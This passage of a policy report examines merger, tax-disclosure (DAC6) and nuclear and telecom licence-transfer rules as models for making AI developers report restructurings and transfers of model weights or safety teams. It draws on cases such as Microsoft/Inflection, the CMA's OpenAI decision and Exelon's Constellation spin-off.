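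The notices would also be of limited use to an AI safety regulator. The Digital Markets Act allows authorities to use Article 14 information only for the purposes of that Act and for EU and national merger control. The Commission's AI Office could not simply rely on a notice when enforcing the AI Act, even though the Commission had received it. A similar system for AI restructurings would need to name the safety regulator as a recipient and safety supervision as a permitted use.

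It would also need a different list of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the seven, and in October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X, which xAI bought five months later. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) points out that the Act does not deal with the minority stakes and compute agreements through which an undesignated company may come to depend on a gatekeeper. Article 14 also does not cover transfers within a group, because EU merger law does not treat them as changes of control.

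### The US exemption and licence-and-hire deals

The US has required notice of large mergers since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Parties to a deal above a set value, about $134 million in 2026, must generally file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait 30 days before closing.

The rules treat an ultimate parent and everything it controls as a single "person", so a sale from one subsidiary to another has the same person on both sides and is generally exempt. This makes sense for competition law, which addresses deals between companies that might otherwise compete. Moving a business between subsidiaries of one parent should not affect prices. Under this exemption, Model Company could assign weights worth $100 billion to New Company without telling either agency.

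An individual or company that holds at least half of the votes for a corporation's directors usually counts as controlling it. If Musk held that many votes in both SpaceX and xAI when they merged, he already controlled both companies, and the deal, reported at $250 billion, needed no filing. The companies closed the deal two days after signing, so either they had filed early enough for the waiting period to end by then, which the rules permit, or no waiting period applied.

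An outside company can also avoid filing by hiring a developer's staff and licensing its models instead of buying the business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the models and license them to others. Premerger rules generally do not count a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of staff as an acquisition of assets. Inflection remained a separate company and kept its model weights, but most of the people who understood them now worked for Microsoft.

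Several authorities examined the Inflection deal anyway. *M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and Germany's Federal Cartel Office closed their inquiries because of Inflection's limited market presence. The European Commission considered the deal a merger in substance, but the member states that had asked it to investigate withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling. Brazil ordered a merger review under a power that covers deals below its thresholds. The FTC opened an investigation, which was still open in June 2025, more than a year after the staff had moved.

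These reviews show that an authority can examine a deal regardless of its form once it knows about it. But Microsoft's hiring was public from the first day, and the authorities were examining its effect on competition. A small market share was a good reason for them not to pursue the matter, but it would reassure a safety regulator much less, because a developer with few customers can still hold dangerous model weights or lose everyone who knew how to assess them.

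US agencies can also ask about arrangements that require no filing. In early 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships for a study that covered Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Since 2025, Washington and Colorado have also required companies based there to send the state attorney general a copy of any federal premerger filing. This takes little extra work, but the state receives nothing if a transfer is exempt from the federal rules.

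### The Microsoft and OpenAI decision

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control (the practical ability to determine it) and a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft, which already had material influence, had gained de facto control.

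In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not. The table compares the evidence, as Vaithyanathan describes it, with the position after OpenAI's recapitalisation in October.

| | Evidence before the CMA | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, but OpenAI had new investors, such as Thrive Capital, and a bank credit facility | Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27%, assuming conversion of all convertible interests |
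| Compute | Microsoft had gone from exclusive supplier to a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could build elsewhere | Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal |
| Technology | Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property | Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI technologies |
| Governance | Microsoft had informal access to OpenAI's decision-making | The Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors |

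The evidence included a change to the compute agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI had announced on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Microsoft had also given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board during the investigation. The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so facts like these could matter a good deal to the outcome.

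Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft "never resolved into independence" but took another form. That describes the relationship fairly, but the October changes do not clearly undermine the CMA's conclusion. Microsoft's 27% stake suggests influence, which the CMA had already found. Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal, which reduced its hold over OpenAI's compute, and it cannot appoint the directors. If the CMA had looked again in November 2025, it might well have reached the same conclusion.

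The CMA had no general right to be told that the facts had changed. Notifying it of a merger is voluntary, and a finding that no merger has taken place carries no conditions to monitor. The parties had to answer the CMA's questions truthfully during the investigation, but merger law did not require them to update those answers afterwards. If Microsoft later gained de facto control, the CMA could open a new case, generally within four months of completion or of the important facts becoming public, whichever was later. That time limit is easy to apply to a share purchase, which has a clear date, but difficult to apply to influence that grows through a series of contracts.

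British law has two notification duties relevant to Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI. Since 2025, companies that the CMA designates as having "strategic market status" have had to report certain share purchases before completing them, but Microsoft did not have that status in October 2025. The National Security and Investment Act might have applied, because 27% is above its first threshold of 25%. That depends on how the Act would count Microsoft's shares and votes and on what AI work OpenAI does in Britain. If Microsoft did notify, the public would not know, because the government keeps notifications confidential and publishes only notices of final orders.

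The CMA could read about the restructuring in Microsoft's own announcement. Companies also tell it about many deals voluntarily. According to Mondaq, they sent its merger intelligence team 217 briefing papers in 2025-26, compared with 39 in 2017-18. Companies do this because a short paper costs less than an investigation after the deal closes. This incentive depends on the CMA having the power to investigate the deal, so it would not encourage a developer to report an internal transfer of weights.

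Vaithyanathan suggests extending merger control, or rules like the Digital Markets Act, to cover dependence that builds up over time. She acknowledges that a standard broad enough to do this could also catch ordinary investment. A notification rule could avoid most of this problem by listing specific events, such as the end of an exclusive compute contract or a new licence to a developer's weights. The company would report each event when it happened, and the authority could decide later whether it amounted to control.

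## The EU's tax disclosure rules for transfers inside a corporate group

An accountant who helps an EU company move software rights to a foreign affiliate may have to report the plan to a tax authority within 30 days. This requirement can apply even when both companies have the same ultimate owner, whereas merger rules generally don't cover such transfers. Tax authorities care about them because moving an asset between affiliates can also move the taxable profits it earns.

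The duty comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2018/822* (2018), known as DAC6 because it produced the sixth version of the EU's Directive on Administrative Cooperation in tax. Member states have applied it since July 2020. It is meant to give tax authorities early notice of potentially aggressive cross-border tax planning, preferably before anyone carries out the plan. The directive does not require the authorities to consent to the plan, and if they do not respond to a report, that does not mean they accept the arrangement.

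### Advisers report first

DAC6 places the duty to report first on "intermediaries", meaning anyone who designs, markets, organises or manages a reportable arrangement. The term also covers accountants, notaries and others who help with one, if they know or could reasonably be expected to know that they are doing so. An intermediary must have some link to the EU, such as tax residence or membership of a professional association there. If several intermediaries worked on the same arrangement, each must report it unless it can prove that another has already filed the same information.

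The company has to report the arrangement to the tax authority if it planned the arrangement in-house or if professional secrecy excuses its advisers from reporting (European Commission, 2018). Otherwise its advisers have to report it. They risk a penalty if they don't, and they usually gain only a fee from the arrangement.

The 30 days begin on the day after the earliest of three events:

- an adviser makes the arrangement available for implementation;
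- the arrangement is ready for implementation;
- someone takes the first step in implementing it.

An adviser who only assisted counts 30 days from the day after giving the help.

DAC6 can give the authority notice before or after a transfer, depending on how quickly the group acts. Suppose that on 1 March an accounting firm gives a group a finished plan for moving its software rights abroad. The report is due by 31 March. If the group signs the transfer on 1 June, the authority will have had two months' warning, but if it signs on 5 March, the authority may not find out until more than three weeks later.

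It can be hard to say when a plan became "available" or "ready". The European Court of Auditors' *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024) found uncertainty about both terms in the five member states its auditors visited.

### The hallmarks

DAC6 does not define aggressive tax planning. It lists "hallmarks", features that suggest a risk of tax avoidance, and a cross-border arrangement with at least one of them is reportable. The hallmarks fall into five categories:

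| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| A. General signs | The adviser's fee depends on how much tax the client saves |
| B. Known schemes | A company buys a loss-making business to use its losses |
| C. Cross-border transactions | Companies claim depreciation on the same asset in two countries |
| D. Concealment | A chain of shell companies makes the beneficial owners unidentifiable |
| E. Prices within a group | A company moves assets to a foreign affiliate and loses most of its projected earnings |

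The hallmarks in categories A and B, and some in C, count only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits that someone could reasonably expect from the arrangement. Category E has no such condition, so a group that moves its software abroad may have to report the move even if it does so only to be nearer its engineers.

Two of the hallmarks in category E could apply to AI developers. The simpler one covers transfers of "hard-to-value intangibles" between associated companies. An intangible qualifies if no reliable comparison exists and the forecasts of what it will earn are highly uncertain. The weights of a newly trained frontier model would probably qualify, because few developers have sold such weights and nobody knows how soon a better model will replace them. If an Irish company assigned those weights to an affiliate in Singapore, a report would probably be due regardless of the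 effect on the Irish company's profits. An older model with several years of licence income would be easier to value and might not qualify.

#### Losing half the projected earnings

The other hallmark covers cross-border transfers of functions, risks or assets within a group. "Risks" here means commercial risks, such as bearing the loss if a product fails, not dangers from AI. A report is due if the transferor's projected annual earnings before interest and taxes for the three years after the transfer are less than half what they would have been without it.

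Suppose an invented firm, Dutch Company, owns the rights to an accounting program and plans to assign them to a sister company in Singapore. It will keep a business helping customers to use the program. Its projected earnings, in millions of euros, are:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the transfer | 40 | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| With the transfer | 16 | 20 | 24 | 60 |
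| Share kept | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Dutch Company would keep 40% of its earnings, so a report is due. If it also kept the rights for its European customers and expected to earn €90 million, it would keep 60%, and this hallmark would not apply.

Whether the group must report a transfer depends on its own earnings forecasts. If it forecasts €150 million without the transfer, the threshold is half that amount, so it must report if it forecasts €74 million with the transfer but not if it forecasts €76 million. Officials cannot later check the forecast without the transfer against actual earnings, because the transfer went ahead.

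The directive also does not specify whether to compare earnings for each year or the three-year total. If Dutch Company expected to earn €25 million, €24 million and €23 million after the transfer, it would keep well over half of its earnings in the first year but only 48% over the three years. It also does not specify how to treat the price of the rights. If the sister company paid €100 million for them in the first year and the whole sum counted as earnings, Dutch Company's total would rise from €60 million to €160 million, and the transfer would fall outside the test.

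The formula works worst for companies that lose money, as AI developers often do. Suppose a developer expects to lose €100 million a year, but would lose only €60 million after transferring its model and the cost of running it to a foreign affiliate. Half of −100 is −50, and −60 is lower than −50, so under a literal reading the developer must report the transfer even though its results have improved. If the loss shrank to €40 million, no report would be due. A sensible tax official would not want to apply the rule this way, but the directive gives no alternative formula for losses.

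### One filing for 27 tax authorities

An adviser or company files in only one member state, usually the one where it is resident for tax. The report identifies the advisers, the taxpayer and, where appropriate, its associated companies. It also gives the hallmark, the value of the arrangement, the date of the first step and the countries likely to be affected. It includes a summary of the arrangement in abstract terms, without revealing trade secrets.

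The tax authority then passes the information to all the other member states through a central directory, within one month of the end of the quarter in which it received the report. Whether Dutch Company's accountant files on 1 January or 31 March, the other authorities should have the report by the end of April, so they may wait nearly four months for it.

The Commission provides the directory but cannot see the names, the summaries or the details of other people affected, so its AI Office could not use it to find out which developer had moved its weights. For acquisitions by large platforms, by contrast, the Commission itself receives the notices and passes them on.

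DAC6 also covers only arrangements that involve at least two countries, one of which must be an EU member state. If a French developer assigned its weights to a French sister company and everyone involved was French, no one would have to report it. A transfer from California to Nevada would also fall outside the rules unless someone in the EU took part.

### What authorities did with 53,000 reports

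Between mid-2020 and the end of 2023, member states uploaded more than 53,000 reports to the directory, according to the European Court of Auditors. Germany accounted for 49.3% (about 26,000) and France, the EU's second-largest economy, for 1.9% (about 1,000). Part of the difference may come from where advisers are based, since each report goes to a single country. But a gap this wide also suggests that countries, or their advisers, apply the hallmarks very differently.

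The auditors visited Ireland, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands and examined how each had used ten reports that concerned it. Tax authorities had used only 16% of the 50 reports for further proceedings. The sample is small and the auditors chose the countries partly for their risks, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole EU. Four of the five countries did not analyse the directory systematically and consulted it only when a tax inspector asked, so officials probably never assessed many of the unused reports. They may have read others and reasonably decided that no action was needed.

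The Netherlands was the exception. In 2023 it introduced software that scores each report on features such as the arrangement's value, the taxpayer's size and particular hallmarks. A dedicated team examines the riskiest reports by hand. This approach uses fairly few resources to handle a large number of filings, but it depends on the quality of the information in them.

That quality was uneven. Three of the five countries checked only whether the required fields were complete. The standard form had no compulsory field for naming a non-EU country involved in an arrangement, so a computer search for Singapore might miss a report on a move there. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) found the same omission and added that authorities struggled with abstract free-text descriptions.

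The Commission's evaluation was more favourable, finding that member states had significantly increased their use of information exchanged under the wider directive. It also found that DAC6 reports were better suited to identifying risks than to calculating a particular company's tax. The evaluation is compatible with the less favourable finding because it covered a larger system, much of which handles routine data about incomes and bank accounts.

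#### Penalties

Each member state sets its own penalties for failing to report. The maximum was €20,000 a year in Cyprus and €900,000 in the Netherlands, which raised it to €1.03 million in 2024. An advisory firm with offices in several countries might choose to file where the penalties are lowest. The choice had made no difference, because none of the five countries had imposed a penalty by the time of the audit. The auditors thought uncertainty about the rules might be one reason for this.

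The Commission had proposed minimum penalties for the wider directive, but the member states' governments rejected them. Its evaluation concluded that the problem remained.

#### Over-reporting and cost

Unclear rules can lead to both over-reporting and under-reporting, because cautious advisers file whenever a hallmark might apply, while others decide that doubtful cases fall outside the rules. The Commission expects both problems to shrink with experience, but not to disappear, because countries' tax policies differ.

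Estimates of the cost of complying with DAC6 are hard to reconcile. The evaluation put the yearly cost of the wider directive to businesses at €604 million, of which €550 million came from reporting financial accounts. That leaves at most €54 million for everything else, including DAC6. Seven months later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), which argued for fewer reports, put the cost of complying with DAC6 alone at up to about €340 million a year. At roughly 15,000 reports a year, the cost per report would be at most €3,600 based on the evaluation and up to about €22,000 based on the proposal. The two documents may count different things, such as the work of checking arrangements that turn out not to be reportable.

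The benefits of DAC6 are even less certain. According to the evaluation, the wider directive brings in an estimated €6.8 billion a year, but all of this comes from other kinds of exchange, mainly reports by multinationals on their profits in each country. DAC6 may still deter some schemes, but those that groups drop to avoid reporting them don't appear in the filings.

### The limits of adviser reporting

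Lawyers know about many restructurings before anyone else outside the company, but legal professional privilege keeps much of what clients tell them secret. DAC6 lets member states excuse advisers from reporting where a report would breach that privilege. As originally written, it required an excused lawyer to tell the other advisers on the arrangement that they now had to report it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled against part of this in December 2022, in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*. As the Commission's proposal summarises the law, a lawyer bound by privilege does not have to notify another adviser who is not the lawyer's client. Such a notice would reveal that the client had consulted the lawyer. The lawyer must still tell the client about the client's own duty to report.

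In a second Belgian case, decided in July 2024, the court kept this special protection for lawyers and did not extend it to other professions. It also rejected the argument that the directive was invalid because terms such as "arrangement" and "intermediary" were too vague, finding them broad but clear enough. Wahl notes in *ECA Report* that a September 2024 ruling also strengthened the protection of communications between lawyers and clients.

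If Dutch Company's only outside adviser is a lawyer whom privilege excuses from reporting, Dutch Company must file the report itself. The authority should receive the same information, but not from the independent source that adviser reporting was meant to provide. An accountant who also worked on the plan has her own duty to report, but she may have seen too little of the plan to recognise a hallmark and can no longer count on the lawyer to alert her.

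An arrangement can also go unreported when two countries apply the rules differently. The Court of Auditors describes a taxpayer in one member state who makes an arrangement with a company outside the EU, using an adviser in a second member state. The adviser has a waiver from reporting because of privilege, and passes the duty to the taxpayer. The taxpayer's own country reads the hallmarks narrowly and doesn't require a report, so neither country's authority learns of the arrangement. All five countries the auditors visited granted such waivers, and the eligible professions included accountants as well as lawyers.

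A duty on advisers to report restructurings of AI developers would have the same limits, since lawyers usually draft the contracts that assign weights or merge companies. It would work better for lenders, accountants and data-centre operators, who generally have no comparable right to refuse to report. But an engineer can copy weights to an affiliate without consulting any of them, so the company itself would also need a duty to report from the start.

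### The proposed reform

Companies and advisers have complained about DAC6 for years. VATupdate's *DAC evaluation factual summary report on public consultation* (2025) reported that respondents found DAC6 complex and costly, particularly for large multinationals, and wanted longer deadlines and clearer rules. In a later consultation, which drew 60 written responses, businesses asked the Commission to delete the general hallmarks in category A and to explain when a tax advantage counts as a main benefit. Several wanted an exemption for groups subject to the EU's 15% minimum tax on large multinationals.

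Most respondents to the later consultation were businesses, their associations or tax advisers, who would save money under lighter rules. Their complaint about clarity is still fair, because the Court of Auditors, which does not have to file reports, made it too. The law firm Loyens & Loeff observed in *European Commission publishes second evaluation of the Directive on Administrative Cooperation* that the Commission's criticisms of DAC6 largely repeated the auditors'.

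In June 2026 the Commission proposed to grant much of what businesses had asked for:

- Advisers would have 90 days to report, counted from the first step in implementation.
- Category A would disappear.
- Groups subject to the 15% minimum tax would no longer have to report some arrangements.
- Only lawyers and others whom national law allows to represent clients in legal proceedings could claim privilege.
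- Reports would still have to state that a non-EU country was involved.

The new deadline would change DAC6 the most. In the earlier example, the accounting firm delivered its plan on 1 March and the group signed the transfer on 1 June. The report is due two months before the signing under the present rule, but would be due around the end of August, almost three months after the signing, under the proposal. The Commission argues that the first step gives a clear starting point and that more time would produce better reports. Both arguments are reasonable, but the change would give up the early warning that DAC6 was supposed to provide. That loss might not matter much to tax authorities, since they can usually collect unpaid tax later. But a report almost three months after the transfer would be far less useful to an authority worried about the weights of a dangerous model.

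The exemption makes sense for tax but would not suit a safety rule. A group that pays at least 15% everywhere gains less by moving profits between countries, but the size of its tax bill is unrelated to whether it has moved a model or lost a safety team. The minimum tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million, which would include the largest AI developers. However, the exemption would apply only where a country's own top-up tax brings the rate to 15% and the country gives the group no related benefit in return.

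The Commission's explanation of the proposal mentions no change to the test for intragroup transfers, so Dutch Company would still have to compare the same two forecasts unless the exemption covered it. The proposal needs unanimous agreement from the member states. Ireland, which chairs their negotiations in the second half of 2026, wants a deal by the end of the year and has scheduled nine meetings, according to *Recasting DAC* (2026) by the law firm Matheson. Matheson's *The DAC Recast* (2026) describes that timetable as ambitious.

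### Adapting the rules to AI developers

An AI rule could use three parts of DAC6 that do not depend on tax. A list of reportable events means officials do not have to prove that a company meant to escape supervision. A 30-day deadline that starts running when a plan is ready can give an authority time to ask questions. DAC6 also treats a series of arrangements as one, which makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting a large transfer into several small ones. An AI rule could also cover domestic transfers.

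The earnings test would work poorly for AI because it measures what the transferor loses. A developer that copies its weights to an affiliate still has its own copy, and if it also kept its customers, its earnings might not fall at all. The hallmark for hard-to-value intangibles is a better template because it depends on what the company transfers. An AI rule could drop the question of value and require a report whenever another legal entity receives the weights of a model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

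Compute is easier to measure than future earnings, and an authority can count chips without knowing their price. Suppose Chip Company runs 100,000 chips and plans to transfer 60,000 to an affiliate. It would keep 40%, so a test based on losing half its chips would require a report. An official could check the count against purchase records or electricity use, but could not check an earnings forecast this way. The test would need to count chips that a company has the right to use as well as those it owns, because developers rent many of theirs.

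Safety responsibility is the hardest of the three to express in money. A safety team is a "function" in the ordinary sense of the word, so moving it to a foreign affiliate could count as a transfer under DAC6. But suppose the team costs Dutch Company €20 million a year, and after the move the affiliate charges it €21 million a year for the same safety assessments. Dutch Company's projected earnings over three years would fall from €150 million to €147 million, which is far too small a drop to meet the threshold. If the affiliate stopped doing the assessments and charged nothing, Dutch Company's earnings would rise. A useful trigger would have to be a change in who employs the team or who can stop a release.

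An AI version of the central directory would also receive far fewer reports than the tax directory, because there are few frontier developers. A small office could read every filing if the form had compulsory fields for the entities that gave up and received the weights and the country where each is based.

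## Prior consent to licence transfers in US nuclear power and telecommunications

The owner of an American nuclear power plant cannot spin it off, or put a new parent company above it, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees in writing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a similar power over radio licences and international telephone carriers, although it lets some companies report a reorganisation afterwards if the same person stays in control. Both regulators can refuse a transfer, unlike EU tax authorities, which only receive reports of one.

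The nuclear and telecommunications regulators get their power over transfers from the licence. A buyer that takes over a reactor without one cannot lawfully run it. No general licence to develop frontier AI is known to exist. New York requires developers to file a disclosure statement to operate there, but it does not judge whether a developer is fit to file one. If a government did license frontier developers, it could check restructurings when a licence was about to change hands.

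### What the NRC requires

*Transfer of licenses*, the NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers direct and indirect transfers. A direct transfer changes who may possess or operate the plant, while an indirect transfer changes only who controls the licensed company. If Model Company held a reactor licence, assigning the licence to New Company would be a direct transfer, and spinning off Model Company would be an indirect one. The rule has no express exception for companies with the same ultimate owner.

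Congress imposed the requirement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the NRC to secure "full information" before it consents. The NRC's *Domestic License Transfers Streamlined* states that these transfers generally change ownership at the corporate level without technical changes to a plant's operation. They therefore resemble the AI restructurings described earlier, which can leave the chatbot unchanged. They are also common, with more than 115 applications reviewed since 1999, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Transfers*.

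The company that will hold the licence has to show much the same things as a first-time applicant:

- **Technical competence.** It must identify itself and show that it is qualified to run the plant.
- **Money to operate.** Unless it is an electric utility, it must estimate the plant's costs for each of the first five years and say where the money will come from.
- **Money to close down.** It must give reasonable assurance that it can pay for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and removing the radioactive material. Owners usually build up a trust fund for this.

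The application must also explain the purpose and nature of the transaction. The NRC approves the transfer if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful, so officials don't have to decide whether the deal is a good idea.

Foreign ownership can rule a buyer out, because the Act bars foreign control of reactors. In a staff paper, the NRC (2016) reported that its staff had approved only one application with more than 50% foreign ownership. In that case a foreign company owned the applicant, but the staff considered who owned the foreign company and found that US citizens held most of its shares.

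### Exelon's spin-off of Constellation

Exelon Corporation owned regulated electric utilities and Exelon Generation, which sold power from its plants on the open market. In 2021 Exelon decided to separate the two by placing Exelon Generation under a new company, later named Constellation Energy Corporation, and distributing that company's shares to Exelon's shareholders. The licences covered 23 operating reactors and five being decommissioned, according to an NRC press release (2021).

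Exelon Generation would remain the same Pennsylvania company under a new name and would keep running the same reactors. It still needed consent because control of it would pass to a different company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Exelon Generation applies to the NRC |
| 3 May | The NRC invites comments and requests for a hearing |
| 14 June to 12 July | Two advocacy groups, the state of Illinois and EDF Inc. ask for hearings |
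| 29 September | Exelon Generation revises its financial forecasts |
| 16 November | NRC staff approve the transfer, with conditions |
| 16 December | Exelon announces New York's approval, the last it needs |
| 1 February 2022 | The spin-off takes effect |
| 14 February | The NRC's commissioners refuse the remaining hearing requests |

The NRC took 264 days to approve the transfer, and the spin-off took place 341 days after the application. The NRC was not the only cause of delay, because New York's utility regulator took a month longer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had approved the deal in August, according to Exelon (2021).

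The NRC's *In the Matter of Exelon Generation Company, LLC* (2021) explains that the application covered more than the change at the top of the corporate structure. Exelon Generation also asked for consent to an internal change, which would put the companies that owned three New York plants under a new intermediate holding company, and asked to replace the contracts for operating services and financial support at four plants.

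Those contracts are the closest parallel to safety responsibility at an AI developer. California may learn of an amendment to the contract behind OpenAI's safety committee only after it takes effect, but a licensing authority could require its approval of the new contract before the old one ended. It could also require prior approval when a developer arranged to buy safety assessments from a sister company.

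#### The dispute over money

The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, argued that Constellation would be financially weaker without Exelon's utilities. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, supported it with a list of costs that might fall on the new company:

- If a nuclear accident anywhere in the country caused more than $450 million of damage, each large reactor could owe up to $137 million towards the excess. For 18 reactors, that would be about $2.5 billion.
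- Removing non-radioactive contamination from the sites could cost nearly $1 billion.
- Fees for the disposal of fuel used before 1983 were still unpaid, and with interest they came to $1.208 billion by Exelon's own account.

Exelon answered that its utilities did not subsidise the reactors and that federal and state rules forbade them to. It had already disclosed the fuel fees in its accounts. The commissioners sided with Exelon on every point that affected the outcome in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022). The group had not challenged the forecast that the plants' revenue would cover their costs, and no rule required a licensee to own diverse assets. The commissioners accepted that cleaning up one site could in principle take money from reactors still running, but they found the $1 billion figure too speculative.

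Bradford still had a point, because the spin-off removed the possibility that a rich parent would rescue the subsidiary in an emergency. A parent can choose to do this even if it has never done so before and has no duty to. The NRC's financial test does not measure that possibility, because it covers whether the licensee can meet its expected costs. For this test, the NRC accepts "plausible assumptions and forecasts", a lower standard than the "extremely high assurance" it demands of reactor design.

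The forecasts changed during the review. Exelon Generation first assumed that four Illinois plants would close early, which left one of them, Byron, short of decommissioning money. It said that surety bonds, which are guarantees from an outside firm, would cover any shortfall. Illinois then passed subsidies for three of the plants, including Byron, and the company committed to running the fourth until 2027. The revised application projected no shortfall. If Exelon had only had to notify the NRC in February, the agency might have been left with forecasts that were wrong by the autumn.

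#### The conditions

The NRC attached several conditions to its approval:

- Exelon Generation and the renamed owner of the FitzPatrick plant had to prove by the date of the transfer that the licensees had the required insurance.
- At least five business days before closing, the applicants had to supply the final names of the new companies, and the names, addresses and citizenship of the new holding companies' directors and principal officers. They had to do so under oath.
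- They also had to confirm, by the same deadline, that every other regulator had approved.
- The approval would lapse if the spin-off did not close within a year.

The second condition was necessary because the companies the NRC had approved did not yet have names, and its order calls them "HoldCo" and "SpinCo". An authority that consents to a transfer months in advance will often need a second, shorter notice just before closing that gives the final details.

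The order also reserved the commissioners' power to rescind or change the approval after a hearing, but they did not decide whether to hold one until 13 days after the spin-off. People who live near a reactor can usually take part in licensing cases on that basis alone. For indirect transfers, the NRC requires them to show how the change of ownership itself could harm them, because neither the operator nor the plant changes.

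### The FCC's two kinds of transfer

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act forbids anyone to transfer a radio station licence, or control of a company that holds one, unless the FCC finds that the transfer serves the public interest. Many company reorganisations change the legal form but leave the same party in control. The FCC calls these *pro forma* transfers and distinguishes them from substantial transfers, which put a different party in actual control.

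In 1998 the FCC stopped requiring certain wireless carriers to get prior approval for pro forma transfers, which leave ultimate control of a licence unchanged (FCC, *Public Mobile Radio Services, Personal Communications Services, Wireless Communications Services*, 1998). It reasoned that it had already reviewed the person in ultimate control when that person first obtained the licence, so a new review would add nothing. The FCC later brought its procedures for international carriers closer to those for wireless carriers (FCC, 2002).

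The treatment still varies by service:

| Authorisation | Different party in control | Same party in control |
|---|---|---|
| International carrier | Approval first | Notice within 30 days afterwards |
| Broadcast station | Approval first | Approval first |
| Satellite dish that only receives signals | Notice within 30 days afterwards | No notice of a transfer of control |

#### The test

The FCC's *Assignments and transfers of control* (2015) gives the test for international carriers. A change in ownership from below 50% to 50% or more, or the reverse, always counts as a transfer of control. Whether the transfer is substantial or pro forma depends on who actually runs the company. Officials consider who can appoint more than half of the board and hire and fire senior executives, who takes part in major decisions, who pays the bills and receives the profits, and who can use the facilities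 freely.

The FCC presumes that some changes are pro forma, provided the underlying owners stay substantially the same. These changes include a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary, a change of legal form and reincorporation in another jurisdiction.

This test would have removed the doubt over whether SpaceX's purchase of xAI was a change of control. SpaceX's move to full ownership would have counted as a transfer of control, and Musk's earlier control of xAI would have affected only whether the transfer was pro forma. If it was pro forma, xAI would have had to notify the regulator by 4 March 2026, 30 days after the deal closed; otherwise, it would have needed the regulator's approval beforehand.

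The notice must also certify that the latest change, together with all earlier pro forma transactions, has not put a different party in control. A group therefore can't hand over a carrier through a series of small transactions, each labelled pro forma. The same certification would be useful in an AI rule, although it would not catch a shift of power that involved no transactions, such as the gradual replacement of cautious directors at OpenAI.

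The FCC says it has referred certain transfers to other federal agencies for advice on national security and law enforcement when a foreign investor holds 10% or more of the applicant. Under a new rule (FCC, 2026), licence holders must also attest whether a foreign adversary controls them. According to Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2026), a change of ownership can require a new filing, and in serious cases a company that fails to file can lose its licence. The rule took effect in June 2026, but the FCC postponed compliance with parts of it.

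### Transfers the FCC learned of late

In late 2006 Turner Broadcasting reorganised its subsidiaries, one of which held 49 licences for wireless and international radio services. Turner transferred control of that subsidiary and then assigned the licences to another. These services required prior FCC approval even for pro forma changes like Turner's. Turner applied almost three years late, according to the law firm Wiley's *Remember--Reorganizations May Require Prior FCC Approval*. The published account does not explain whether Turner misread the rules or overlooked them.

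Other companies have failed to meet even the lighter duty. The mobile operator América Móvil reached a settlement over pro forma transfers that its subsidiaries completed without properly notifying the FCC (*In the Matter of América Móvil, S.A.B. de C.V*, FCC, 2024). *FCC Dings América Móvil For Lack Of Notice On Stock Reorg* (Dreid, 2024) reported that the company admitted breaking the rules.

Three cases show how long such errors can last and how little they can cost.

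| Company | What it did without approval | Time before it was put right or settled | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Moved 49 licences between subsidiaries | Almost three years | $16,000 |
| A broadcasting company | Let its shareholder put the company's stock into a trust | A decade or more | $8,000 |
| Skybeam and Digis | Bought 50 microwave licences | Less than a year | $50,000 |

The broadcaster's shareholder still controlled the stations when he died, about ten years after the transfer, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Consent Decrees Remind Broadcasters to Seek FCC Approval for Corporate Changes* (2018). Skybeam and Digis, sister companies that provide wireless internet, had not used a communications lawyer. They reported themselves once they realised their mistake, according to *Inexperience and Inadvertence No Excuse*.

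Companies often reported their own violations. The FCC began to investigate Turner only after granting its late applications. The phone company AccessLine and its parent, Telanetix, came under a new controller in 2010 but did not apply until early 2013. According to Kelley Drye's *FCC Continues to Enforce Transfer of Control Violations*, the FCC approved the change that March and sent its questions shortly afterwards. In both cases, the FCC gave its approval after the transfer rather than before it. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't indicate how many others went undetected.

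Turner's $16,000 payment came to about $327 per licence. Kelley Drye's *Unauthorized Transfer of Control Draws Proposed Fine for Turner Broadcasting* (2010) noted that such fines were small compared with those for junk faxes or privacy violations. Turner probably spent more on staff time than on the payment itself, because the settlement required it to appoint a compliance officer, train employees and report to the FCC every 90 days for three years.

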